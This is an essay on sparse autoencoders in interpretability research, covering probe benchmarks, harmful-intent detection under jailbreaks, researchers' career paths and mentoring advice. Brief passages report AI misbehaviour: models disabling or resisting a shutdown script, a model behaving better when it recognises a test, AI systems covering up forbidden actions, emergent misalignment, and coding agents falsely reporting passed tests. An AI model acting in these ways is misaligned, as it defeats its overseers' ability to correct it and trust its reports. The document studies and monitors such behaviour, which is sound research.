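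Anthropic had given its baseline the whole text too, by taking the highest value of each raw entry at any token. This works poorly, because a single raw entry has no readable meaning and neither does its maximum. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better pooled baseline that learns which tokens matter:

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v).

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, and v holds the weights of an ordinary probe. The wₜ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens whose activations point along another learned direction. Suppose the ordinary probe scores the three tokens of a text 0.1, 3.0 and 0.2. A last-token probe uses only the 0.2. If the wₜ are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the pooled score is 0.01 + 2.4 + 0.02 = 2.43, most of which comes from the important word in the middle.

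They then let both sides choose between pooled and last-token versions, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

These percentages depend on few datasets. They don't correspond to whole numbers out of 60, but they match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so some datasets may be missing from the results. If so, the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of five datasets, and another sample could easily have given 7% or 13% instead of 8.7%. Still, a large part of the apparent gain clearly depended on the baseline.

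At least one published paper resembles the positive version. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers beat baselines on safety-related datasets, but they compared pooled SAE features with baselines that used a single token. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues agree that the choice of baseline matters, but add that nobody can attribute the whole disagreement to it without matching the models, data, feature selection and classifiers.

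### Finding faults in datasets

SAE features looked most useful for finding problems in datasets. One feature, which activates on ungrammatical sentences, picked out many that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Another feature, from a dataset of human and AI writing, activates mainly on punctuation. It led the fellows to notice that the AI texts ended with a period more often, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about AI writing.

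They thought only an SAE could have revealed this. Nanda suggested checking this by running the ordinary logistic regression probe over a large body of general text to see which tokens scored highest. Those were punctuation too. Logistic regression also found the mislabeled sentences.

SAEs still had some advantages. The grammar feature classified the mislabeled sentences considerably better than logistic regression did. The fellows also found it much easier to look up features on Neuronpedia, a website with ready-made descriptions of them, than to investigate an ordinary probe. They suspect that Nanda's check would miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

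Kantamneni and Engels kept seeing promising SAE results shrink once they had worked hard on the baseline. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

One reader of their post imagined an SAE that recovers every feature a model uses, without error. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable because researchers could use it to work out how the model computes its answers, yet it might still lose to the baselines on this test. A model may have no feature for whether a headline ran on the front page. A probe on the full vector can combine thousands of weak clues, but an SAE probe with 16 or 128 features can't. The reader also thought it unfair to use layer 20 for every dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had chosen that layer because the baselines did best there on average, but an SAE may capture a given concept best at another layer.

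Nanda agreed that these results aren't very important if people want SAEs only for discovering features that nobody thought to look for. But he had hoped that SAEs would be useful more broadly, and the results made him less hopeful. He called the point about the layer fair, though he would be surprised if the layer made a big difference. Someone could settle the question by adding probes from several layers to both toolkits.

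Kantamneni and colleagues also say that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Their result is therefore good evidence against using current SAEs to build classifiers for known concepts, but much weaker evidence about whether SAE features match the concepts a model uses.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, objects that studies like this one mostly use clean labels and similar training and test data, and so may underestimate SAE probes in real-world use. The point about labels doesn't fit this study well, since Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half the labels and SAE probes still didn't help. Goodfire's point about similar data is stronger, because the researchers used only eight datasets to test probes on data that differed from the training data.

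### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task with direct safety uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and ran the final test on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The test also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

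An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

To see where the SAE probes went wrong, Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the vectors that the SAE reconstructs. Compared with a probe on the original vectors, its AUC was only about 0.002 lower on prompts like those in training, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. An SAE therefore seems to discard some information that a probe needs to generalize.

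The comparison slightly favors the linear probe because the team had used SAE features to clean the data. A feature for question marks showed them that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have learned to treat any question as harmless.

The team then deprioritized basic research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues say the probing result alone wouldn't have been enough to justify this decision. But other groups had reported failures in using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and the few successes with a clear baseline were mostly in niche settings. The team kept using SAEs to explore data and puzzling behavior, but speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

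Samuel Marks, one of the mentors in Anthropic's MATS stream, disagreed about what had failed. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not have helped, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. He also pointed out that a linear probe used purely as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so if it does the job, that is a reason to doubt the value of interpretability in general, not only of SAEs. Nanda replied that his change of mind rested on many results. He would have been content with SAE probes that did slightly worse than linear ones, but he took the large gap to mean that the SAEs had missed the right concept. That could be because the model has no real concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor.

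The Google DeepMind result supports the fellows' result but is not an independent replication. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, which use SAEs from the same family on the same layer of closely related models. Smith and colleagues also cite a study by Apollo Research, a separate safety organization, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

### Tests and defenses in 2026

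None of this work could check directly whether SAEs find the features a model has, because nobody knows what those are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by building artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and training four SAE designs on them. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A safety researcher looking for signs of a rare behavior would be most interested in the features the SAEs missed.

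When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs almost none. TopK allows the same number of active features for every input, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit explains its success. But the artificial vectors had only 100 entries, while those in real models have thousands. Features overlap less in longer vectors, so the 7–9% isn't an estimate for a real model.

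Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. Either full training adds little, or the usual benchmarks can't detect what it adds.

Some evidence supports blaming the benchmarks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Two were so unreliable that an SAE's score could fall as training continued. The most reliable was a version of the fellows' probing test, which SAEBench had adopted. It uses all 113 datasets, while the older SAEBench probing test uses five. Even with this version, it is hard to distinguish variants of the same SAE design.

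The number of datasets can change the conclusion. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a new design that beats earlier ones on SAEBench's older probing test but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues had already compared eight designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement. Researchers who still believe in SAEs now use the fellows' test to judge their own progress, so a negative paper can remain useful to them.

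Most of the favorable evidence from 2026 concerns other uses. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses SAE features to tell inputs that resemble a model's training data from those that don't, and to find where the model starts relying on spurious features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a system that improves search across several languages by removing the SAE features that encode a text's language. They also report that a steering vector built from raw activations did better than one built from SAE features at making a model answer in a chosen language (84.5 versus 42.3), though the two used different layers.

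They advise anyone who already knows what to detect to begin with a well-tuned probe. They find SAEs more compelling when researchers can reuse one set of features across many questions, or want to discover something they didn't know to look for. This is close to what Nanda and Marks had both said in 2025, and it suggests that the fellows' result narrowed the case for SAEs but didn't eliminate it.

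*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) criticizes SAEs but defends the idea behind them. When a model has more features than its vectors have entries, linear probes can also fail on new combinations of those features. In a toy example, SAEs fail to recover the features but sparse coding succeeds. Sparse coding searches for the best few features for each input separately, whereas an SAE uses one trained encoder for all inputs. If sparse coding also works on large models, more of the SAE-specific skill of people who learned to think about sparse features through SAEs would remain useful than the decline of SAEs suggests.

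### Why the fellows could publish

The fellows' mentor made it easy to report a negative result. Nanda had a stake in SAEs, but he had asked the fellows whether SAEs were useful, so a "no" would still complete the project. He also suggested the check that removed one of their positive findings, and he was the paper's main senior author. In the reporting rule from the previous section, m, the harm to the relationship with the mentor, is therefore zero or negative.

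Nanda's team was running its own test at about the same time and reached the same view, so the fellows had little reason to fear that senior researchers would treat their result as a beginner's mistake. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, accepted the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues for 2025. The forum LessWrong featured the Google DeepMind post prominently, partly because it reported negative results.

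The fellows also had time. They produced the hopeful post in a two-week sprint, but needed several more months to collect the extra datasets and build the stronger baselines. If they had moved on after the sprint, they would have published only the positive result.

They weren't typical newcomers. They had senior support outside the stream from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-authored the paper and whose research group they thank in it. Engels had a national graduate fellowship and had already co-written several papers on SAEs. Because of those papers, he had more to lose if the technique failed, but readers also had a reason to trust him when he said it had.

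The case had so many advantages at once that it's impossible to tell which were necessary. It shows that people who have invested in a technique, and want it to succeed, can still publish strong evidence against it. We can't infer how often this happens, because a stream that discouraged such a result would probably leave no paper to study.

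## Where researchers who began with sparse autoencoders went

Kantamneni and Engels both did well after showing that their technique, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), lost to a simple baseline. Kantamneni now works on interpretability at Anthropic, and Engels joined Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. But they had a prominent paper and senior supporters. Daniel Tan's experience is probably closer to that of an ordinary newcomer, because his work on SAEs mostly didn't succeed. ML Anthology, a database of machine learning publications, lists four papers under *Tan, Daniel*, and none of them is about SAEs.

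### Daniel Tan's six months

Tan was a doctoral student when he read about sparse feature circuits, which map how SAE features influence one another as a model produces an answer. He came away convinced that researchers would soon understand language models from end to end. Tan (2024) recalls in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* that he "committed fully to the nascent SAE bandwagon". At a hackathon, he worked on a tool for displaying the circuits, and he then joined the training phase of Nanda's stream for the summer 2024 MATS program. There he and Jacob Drori tried to extend the circuits with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what one layer of a model computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

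The project showed some promise, but Tan mainly concluded that existing SAEs might be too poor to reveal anything useful about circuits. He also looked for the circuit that makes a small Google model refuse harmful requests, but found little of interest. After about six months he gave up on this line of work.

Tan puts only part of the blame on SAEs. He also mentions a lack of good mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and "mediocre research taste", and says the biggest problem was motivation. He wanted to know what a model's goals and beliefs are, and didn't enjoy refining the methods that might one day reveal them. He also thought interpretability researchers often tried to prove a method valid when they should have been trying to answer a question.

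Tan posted his reasons for leaving on 30 December 2024, when other people were becoming more optimistic. New companies were turning interpretability into products, new SAE designs looked promising, and some past critics were softening their views. He wrote that this made him feel "very conflicted" about his decision. Less than three months later, Nanda's team published its own negative result and deprioritized SAE research.

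So Tan left while employers still valued SAEs. In terms of the earlier model, p was high and his S was small, since he had no SAE paper to lose. His main loss was six months of work. His case is good evidence about what it's like to change technique early, but not about what happens to someone who has three SAE papers when the technique falls out of favor.

Besides the doctorate, he could fall back on his first-author paper at NeurIPS 2024, which found that steering vectors often fail even at the task they were made for. The paper showed that he could test a popular technique carefully.

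In a comment below the essay, Tan considered which of his skills would transfer. He had learned little from interpretability about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing fast research code. He had also learned not to fool himself and to get to a first graph quickly, which he valued as habits but distinguished from concrete skills. He also thought that SAE work done outside a big lab mostly interested other people in interpretability, which would leave a researcher who did it with few possible employers.

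### Tan's second stream

In January 2025 Tan joined Owain Evans's stream at MATS, where researchers mostly study how models behave after training on particular data. He had seriously considered two streams closer to his old work but wanted to try something new.

The switch soon produced results for Tan, who was second author of the paper that described emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. By 1 March Tan was co-writing a post about the open problems the finding raised. Two months earlier he had said that he knew little about fine-tuning, so he probably learned fast and had colleagues who already knew enough.

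Tan was then first author of a paper on inoculation prompting, which the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted for 2026. The method includes an instruction to misbehave in the training examples, which makes the model less likely to learn the misbehavior as a general habit. In *How I made my career choices* (2026), Tan says that after MATS and its extension he briefly led an independent research group, worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and then joined the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. He describes about a year and a half of trying different kinds of work as "a bit bumpy" but very valuable.

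David Chanin, a co-author of the steering vector paper, stayed with SAEs and has also done well, so leaving SAEs may not explain Tan's success. ML Anthology's *Chanin, David* lists a NeurIPS 2025 paper on feature absorption, a fault in which a specific feature sometimes activates in place of a more general one. In 2026 Chanin published the study of SAE benchmarks described earlier. Perhaps researchers who can publish a careful critical paper early on tend to do well whichever technique they choose next.

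### Eight authors of SAE papers

The table below follows eight people who had leading roles in SAE papers between 2023 and 2025. Seven were first authors, and Engels was second author of the probing paper. MATS fellows or alumni worked on each paper, or Nanda co-wrote it. The eight are well-known examples, not a random sample. *Sparse Coding*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists more than 40 papers by about three dozen first authors, only five of whom are in the table. It estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people worked full-time on the subject.

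The last column is based on each person's later publications and current employer. "Unknown" means that these records aren't enough to determine what someone did next, not that they left the field.

| Researcher | SAE paper | Later work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | An early test of SAEs on language models (2023) | Co-author of Anthropic's circuit tracing paper (2025) | Unknown after 2025 |
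| David Chanin | Feature absorption (2024) | Reliability of SAE benchmarks (2026) | Stayed with SAEs |
| Adam Karvonen | SAEBench (2025) | Not established | Unknown |
| Bart Bussmann | SAEs with nested dictionaries (2025) | Not established | Unknown |
| Patrick Leask | Whether SAE features are basic units (2025) | A faster alternative to SAEs (2025) | Unknown after 2025 |
| Julian Minder | Crosscoders, which compare two models (2025) | Training models to have a chosen persona (2026) | Apparently left interpretability |
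| Subhash Kantamneni | SAEs as probes (2025) | Natural Language Autoencoders at Anthropic | Moved within interpretability |
| Joshua Engels | SAEs as probes (2025) | Applied interpretability at Google DeepMind (2025) | Moved within interpretability |

Of the eight researchers, one stayed with sparse autoencoders, two moved to other interpretability work, one seems to have left interpretability, and four could not be traced. The share who left could be anywhere from one in eight to five in eight, which is too wide a range to support any general claim. The four who could be traced all kept doing research.

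Kantamneni and Engels moved to work close to their earlier research. Neuronpedia lists Kantamneni as second author of Anthropic's work on Natural Language Autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in ordinary words. Their goal is close to that of an SAE, but researchers don't have to guess what a feature means from the texts that activate it. Engels wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) with Nanda, Smith and five others. The paper explains that the DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now picks practical safety problems and measures its progress on them. Engels had spent months comparing SAEs with simple baselines, which was good preparation for this approach.

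Minder is harder to classify. An ICLR 2026 paper by Minder, listed in ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, is interpretability work on the traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. The 2026 paper in the table, listed under recent research on MATS's page for *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, is about shaping a model's character from the start of training. One paper may be a side project, so Minder might belong with Kantamneni and Engels.

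Three SAEBench co-authors also changed direction, but the count excludes them because their later success made them easy to find. Joseph Bloom, who wrote a popular software library for SAEs, is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS. Kola Ayonrinde, who has also been at the institute, led a project in Anthropic's fellowship in 2026 that improved the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Curt Tigges works on individual neurons at Goodfire. Like Tan, Ayonrinde used a fellowship to work on a new technique, so these programs may help researchers leave a specialty as well as enter one.

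Most of these people also had Nanda as a mentor or co-author. A strong reference may have helped them more than anything they learned from SAEs, and newcomers with less well-known mentors could find the same moves much harder.

### Arthur Conmy's move

In June 2026 Arthur Conmy, who had worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, moved to Anthropic to work on alignment training. He had co-authored SAEBench and the DeepMind team's post about its new direction, and had mentored MATS fellows.

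A researcher at that stage has results from several techniques, and many potential employers will have worked with him or know someone who has. His G is large, so he can change both technique and research question without starting again. Conmy's example doesn't show that switching is safe for a fellow with one paper.

Counting Conmy's move out of interpretability as damage from SAEs would also be a mistake. He moved about fifteen months after his team had deprioritized them, and people change jobs for many reasons. Any study that treats leaving interpretability as a sign of harm would make this mistake.

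### What employers want now

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term plan to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable components and working out how these interact. SAEs fitted that plan well. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalize.

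One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only a model's text may miss more. Another is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to investigate why. Monitoring and investigation both need people who can work with a model's activations, which SAE researchers have learned to do, but neither requires knowing how to train a good SAE.

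Skill at training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may become even less useful if researchers can use a model's own neurons instead. Neurons are units inside each layer. When a neuron is active, the model multiplies a fixed vector by the neuron's strength and adds the result to the model's running activation vector. If the fixed vector is (0.1, 0.4, 0) and the strength is 2, the neuron adds (0.2, 0.8, 0). A neuron resembles an SAE feature in this way, but its vector is already among the model's weights, so researchers don't have to train a dictionary to find it.

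Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated texts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that it helps to look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in an open Meta model responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

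Jasmine Shone did this work as an Anthropic fellow. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. So neurons seem to share SAEs' weakness when labelled data are available, but they require fewer resources to use.

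Goodfire reached similar conclusions in the same month. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a large open model, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A second model, given short written descriptions of neurons, could predict with 95% accuracy whether they would activate, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the test fairly easy. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons there.

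In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that first led them to tools such as SAEs. If he is right, knowing how to train SAEs will become much less useful. People who can work out what a feature means, and check by switching it off, can do the same with neurons. Tigges, for one, helped write two SAE papers before turning to neurons. But a newcomer who learns only to interpret neurons in 2027 will take much the same risk as one who learned only SAEs in 2023.

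Demand for SAEs hasn't disappeared. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a new kind of SAE from an Anthropic fellowship project and called SAEs "a valuable tool". Google DeepMind's interpretability team has released a second large collection of SAEs and transcoders, for its Gemma 3 models. SAE specialists can still use their knowledge, though there may be fewer jobs that consist mainly of training SAEs.

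### The people who can't be found

Researchers who successfully switched from sparse autoencoders to other work leave papers, staff pages and posts explaining why they moved. Someone who spent a year on sparse autoencoders, published nothing and went back to software engineering usually leaves no public record linking them to the technique. The resulting survivorship bias can be large even when the two groups differ only modestly in visibility.

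Suppose 100 newcomers started with SAEs, of whom 60 are still in research and 40 have left. If a search finds 90% of those who stayed and 10% of those who left, it finds 54 people in research and 4 outside it. The retention rate would then appear to be 93%, when it is actually 60%.

Choosing people by their papers skews the sample further. Someone who was first author on a well-known SAE paper already had a publishable result, and often a mentor who would vouch for them. The people most at risk are those whose SAE project never became a paper, so a list of first authors leaves them out.

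Program records can also miss researchers who began with SAEs. The 20 trainees whom Nanda didn't choose after the winter 2023–24 course had started with SAEs, but a survey of MATS fellows wouldn't normally include them. The records can even miss some of the researchers who succeeded. MATS's page for the probing paper by Kantamneni and colleagues marks only Engels as a fellow, although the project began when both Kantamneni and Engels were in Nanda's research sprint.

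The alumni who praise MATS on its website include the heads of two research organizations. That is reasonable for a page meant to attract applicants, but it doesn't show how often people fail. According to MATS, 80% of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Some of the remaining fifth may have been unable to find a job after their technique declined, while others may have found they preferred something else.

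The *MATS spring 2024 extension retrospective* says that most participants hoped to join a frontier lab (a leading AI company), but it found no clear case of anyone with this plan succeeding. SAEs were still very popular that spring, so people can miss the job they wanted even when their technique is in fashion. A study that ignored this would blame SAEs for too many missed jobs.

### Data that would measure the harm

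A program would need to start with everyone who began training in a technique, including those who dropped out or weren't selected for the next stage. For each person, it would record the technique, the mentor, any earlier publications and the job they wanted. It would also need permission to contact them later and an address that will still work after they leave their university.

The program would then check on them after one, two and three years. Public profiles could fill some gaps, but the program would have to directly contact people who left the field, perhaps offering a small payment for replying. The most useful questions would be whether they had wanted to leave, whether employers had shown less interest in their SAE work after early 2025, and how many months they had spent learning something else. If 40% of those who left didn't answer, the program should report how much the result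 would change if all of the people who didn't answer had been harmed, or if none had.

Estimating the harm would also require comparing SAE fellows with fellows who used other techniques. Suppose that 80% of SAE fellows who finished in 2023 had a research job 18 months later, but only 60% of those who finished in early 2025 did. Suppose also that the share fell from 80% to 70% among other fellows, because the job market had become harder for everyone. The additional 10-percentage-point fall among SAE fellows would be a rough estimate of the harm, though differences in mentors or applicant strength could easily distort it.

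A single program probably couldn't detect an effect of this size. Even the winter 2023–24 cohort, which focused heavily on interpretability, probably had only 20 or so fellows in mechanistic interpretability, and not all of them used SAEs, so two or three people finding jobs would change the percentages by 10 points or more. Several programs could pool their records. Until then, one program could interview every former SAE trainee it can reach, starting with those who have no publications.

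## What mentors can do

Mentors can act before programs pool their records. A mentor frames the project, comments on the write-up and writes the reference, and at each step can reduce what a fellow loses if a technique fails. Most of the measures below take only a few hours. The evidence for them comes mainly from a few mentors' experience, because nobody has compared fellows whose mentors did and didn't use them.

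### Changing course in public

Mentors can tell applicants when a technique is declining, so that they can avoid it. When Nanda invited applications for the summer program in February 2025, he said that he had mostly been interested in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in earlier rounds but was now less excited about them. He was still willing to supervise SAE projects, especially ones that looked for basic faults in SAEs or compared them rigorously with baselines to find out whether they were useful. Applicants knew about his doubts before they committed to a project, and before his team published its own negative result the following month.

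Later that year, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal, and now saw "a high chance this is a medium big deal". In December, he admitted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk to other researchers, that he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving its SAEs' scores without knowing whether the SAEs were useful.

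The day before that talk, Nanda, Smith and colleagues had published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the DeepMind team's new approach in detail. They recommend starting from a "North Star", a goal that would help make future AI safe, and then finding a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models to track progress towards it. If the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when someone is testing them, the proxy task might be to suppress that behavior in a current model that shows it. A proxy task is much like a downstream task, but researchers choose it for its link to the larger goal and replace it if it stops tracking that goal. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss real deception.

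The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but with a time limit. The team aims for two weeks, and then researchers look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the exploration once, with a new deadline. The team often advises less experienced researchers to pick a tentative proxy task at the start, explore for a few days and then reconsider it.

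Fellows in Nanda's stream can now drop a technique without leaving the stream. MATS describes projects there by their aims, such as working out why a model did something worrying, and the methods range from studying a model's internals to editing its chain of thought. A fellow who finds that SAEs don't help will also have an easier time telling Nanda, because he already half expects it.

The change does less for alumni whose papers used SAEs, and it may hurt them. When a prominent mentor writes that SAEs don't justify the field's investment, employers have another reason to discount an SAE paper, so p falls. The post lists skills that interpretability researchers can use elsewhere, such as testing competing explanations of a model's behavior, but an employer still has to judge whether a particular applicant has them.

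A mentor could offer former fellows an updated reference and half an hour's advice on what to learn next. Even if all of Nanda's 60 or so MATS fellows wanted the advice, giving it would take about 30 hours. He may already do this privately, but a standing offer would also reach people who are embarrassed to ask.

### Setting up the project

Before a project starts, mentors can reduce a fellow's dependence on one technique by defining the project as a question. If the first method fails, the fellow keeps the dataset, the evaluation code and the background reading, so switching to another method takes less work.

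Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe a MATS project of this kind by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang. The two wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue, such as a hint that it is in training, when every training example contains the cue and nobody can realistically remove it. They tried several datasets and several methods that failed before finding one that worked, which was to identify the parts of the model's activations that represented the unwanted concept and remove them during training. If their assignment had been to make the first method work, the project might have ended when it failed.

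The DeepMind team chose this example because it went well, so it can't show how often such projects succeed. A question can also be too broad to help, such as "How do we make models honest?", which leaves a fellow with nothing to measure in week one.

A fellow who runs the strongest baseline first will learn of any bad news about the technique before spending much time on it. Sometimes the baseline is enough to answer the whole question. The DeepMind team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through a set of math problems. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. A fellow who had started by training an SAE might have spent weeks reaching the same conclusion.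 The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with that instruction, so the answer doesn't cover every model.

Simple methods can also be the better choice on harder problems. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behavior appeared to have fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team partly suppressed that recognition with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this vector, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

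Before the first experiment, the mentor and fellow should write down a date and a result that would end the project. After eight weeks, almost any result can look like a reason for one more attempt. With a written rule, the fellow doesn't have to suggest giving up on the mentor's idea. The rule can also limit how many versions of the technique the fellow tries, which makes a success by chance less likely.

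The DeepMind team recommends discussing the decision with someone outside the project. It bases its case for deadlines on its regrets about 2024 and its impression that many researchers persist too long. This evidence is weak because a team can easily remember the projects it should have dropped sooner but rarely learns which abandoned ones would have worked.

### Standing behind the result

A mentor can promise at the start to co-sign a negative write-up. This lowers m, the expected damage to the relationship in the reporting rule described earlier. With the numbers from that example, suppose a fellow thinks the mentor is equally likely to be displeased (m = 3) or supportive (m = −1). The expected value of m is then 1, and the right side of the rule is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. This equals the left side, so the rule favors neither reporting nor staying silent. If the mentor's promise is credible, m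 is −1 and the right side falls to 3, so the fellow should report.

A mentor's promise to put their name on a paper should depend on a few checks agreed with the fellow in advance, for example that the fellow tunes the baseline as carefully as the technique and uses enough test data to detect a useful difference. If the mentor still disagrees with the interpretation, they can add a paragraph saying so instead of asking the fellow to soften the abstract. Nanda's co-authorship of the SAE probing paper shows that a mentor with a stake in a technique will sometimes sign. Nobody has tested whether a promise made in advance changes what fellows publish.

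Mentors can use references to describe the part of a fellow's record that employers have trouble seeing. A sentence like "Her SAE paper was accepted at a major conference" loses value if SAEs do. The mentor could instead write: "In week four she noticed that our baseline used only the last word of each text. She rebuilt it, our method's advantage disappeared, and she told me the same day." This remains good evidence of her judgment whatever happens to SAEs. Mentors forget details like these within months, so they should take notes during the program.

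The evidence for this is indirect. The employers MATS interviewed relied heavily on recommendations from people they trusted, but nobody has compared references about judgment with references about results. Results also matter, because a fellow who makes good decisions should usually finish something, and employers will be suspicious of a reference that never mentions finished work.

A second adviser from another research agenda can write another reference and be the outside person at the check-in. Three one-hour meetings, in weeks 2, 4 and 9, might be enough. Liénard and colleagues found that trainees in the life sciences did better when their mentors' work differed, which gives this idea some support, although three hours of advice is far less than a second mentorship. Mentors have little spare time, so two of them could advise each other's fellows. Mentors can also help trainees they don't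 take on find other mentors. In one 2025 round, five trainees whom Nanda didn't take into his stream found other MATS mentors as a result of his training course.

### A ten-week plan

Suppose a mentor who works on SAEs asks a fellow to find out whether a monitor that uses little compute can detect when a coding agent falsely reports that its code passed its tests. The mentor thinks SAE features will help. Labeling is easy because the logs record whether the tests passed, and the mentor has already checked that there are enough transcripts of both true and false reports.

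| Weeks | Work | What the fellow has by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Label the transcripts. Build two baselines: a language model that reads each transcript, and a probe on raw activations that can use every token | A dataset and a working monitor |
| 3–4 | Train classifiers on SAE features, in no more than six versions. Compare the best with the best baseline and decide whether to continue | A fair comparison |
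| 5–7 | If SAEs help, find out why. If not, improve the best baseline. Repeat the comparison on a second model | The main results of one of two papers |
| 8 | Run the final test once, on transcripts that nobody has used | Results that don't depend on lucky choices |
| 9–10 | Write the paper and get comments from both advisers | A draft and a talk |

The decision in week 4 needs a threshold. Suppose SAEs would be worth the extra trouble only if they classified at least 2 percentage points more transcripts correctly than the best baseline. The fellow compares the two on 2,000 transcripts, and they give different answers on 8% of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

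√(0.08 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0063,

or 0.63 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 1.2 points either side of the result. If the SAE classifier is 1 point worse, the interval runs from −2.2 to 0.2. That rules out a 2-point advantage, so the fellow stops working on SAEs. If it is 1 point better, the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 and a useful advantage is still possible. The fellow then gets one extension, to the end of week 6. With only 50 transcripts the interval would extend almost 8 points either side, and the fellow would have no good basis for a decision.

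Week 4 also suits the schedule at MATS, because the fellow could write the midway research plan knowing whether the technique works.

Both versions of the paper would use the same transcripts and baselines. If SAEs help, the paper explains how much and why. Otherwise, it is about the best way to catch false test reports, with the SAE comparison as one result. Readers who don't care about SAEs may still want a good monitor, so the second version should be easier to publish than a paper reporting only that SAEs failed. But it could make the negative result easy to miss, so the mentor should insist that the abstract mentions it.

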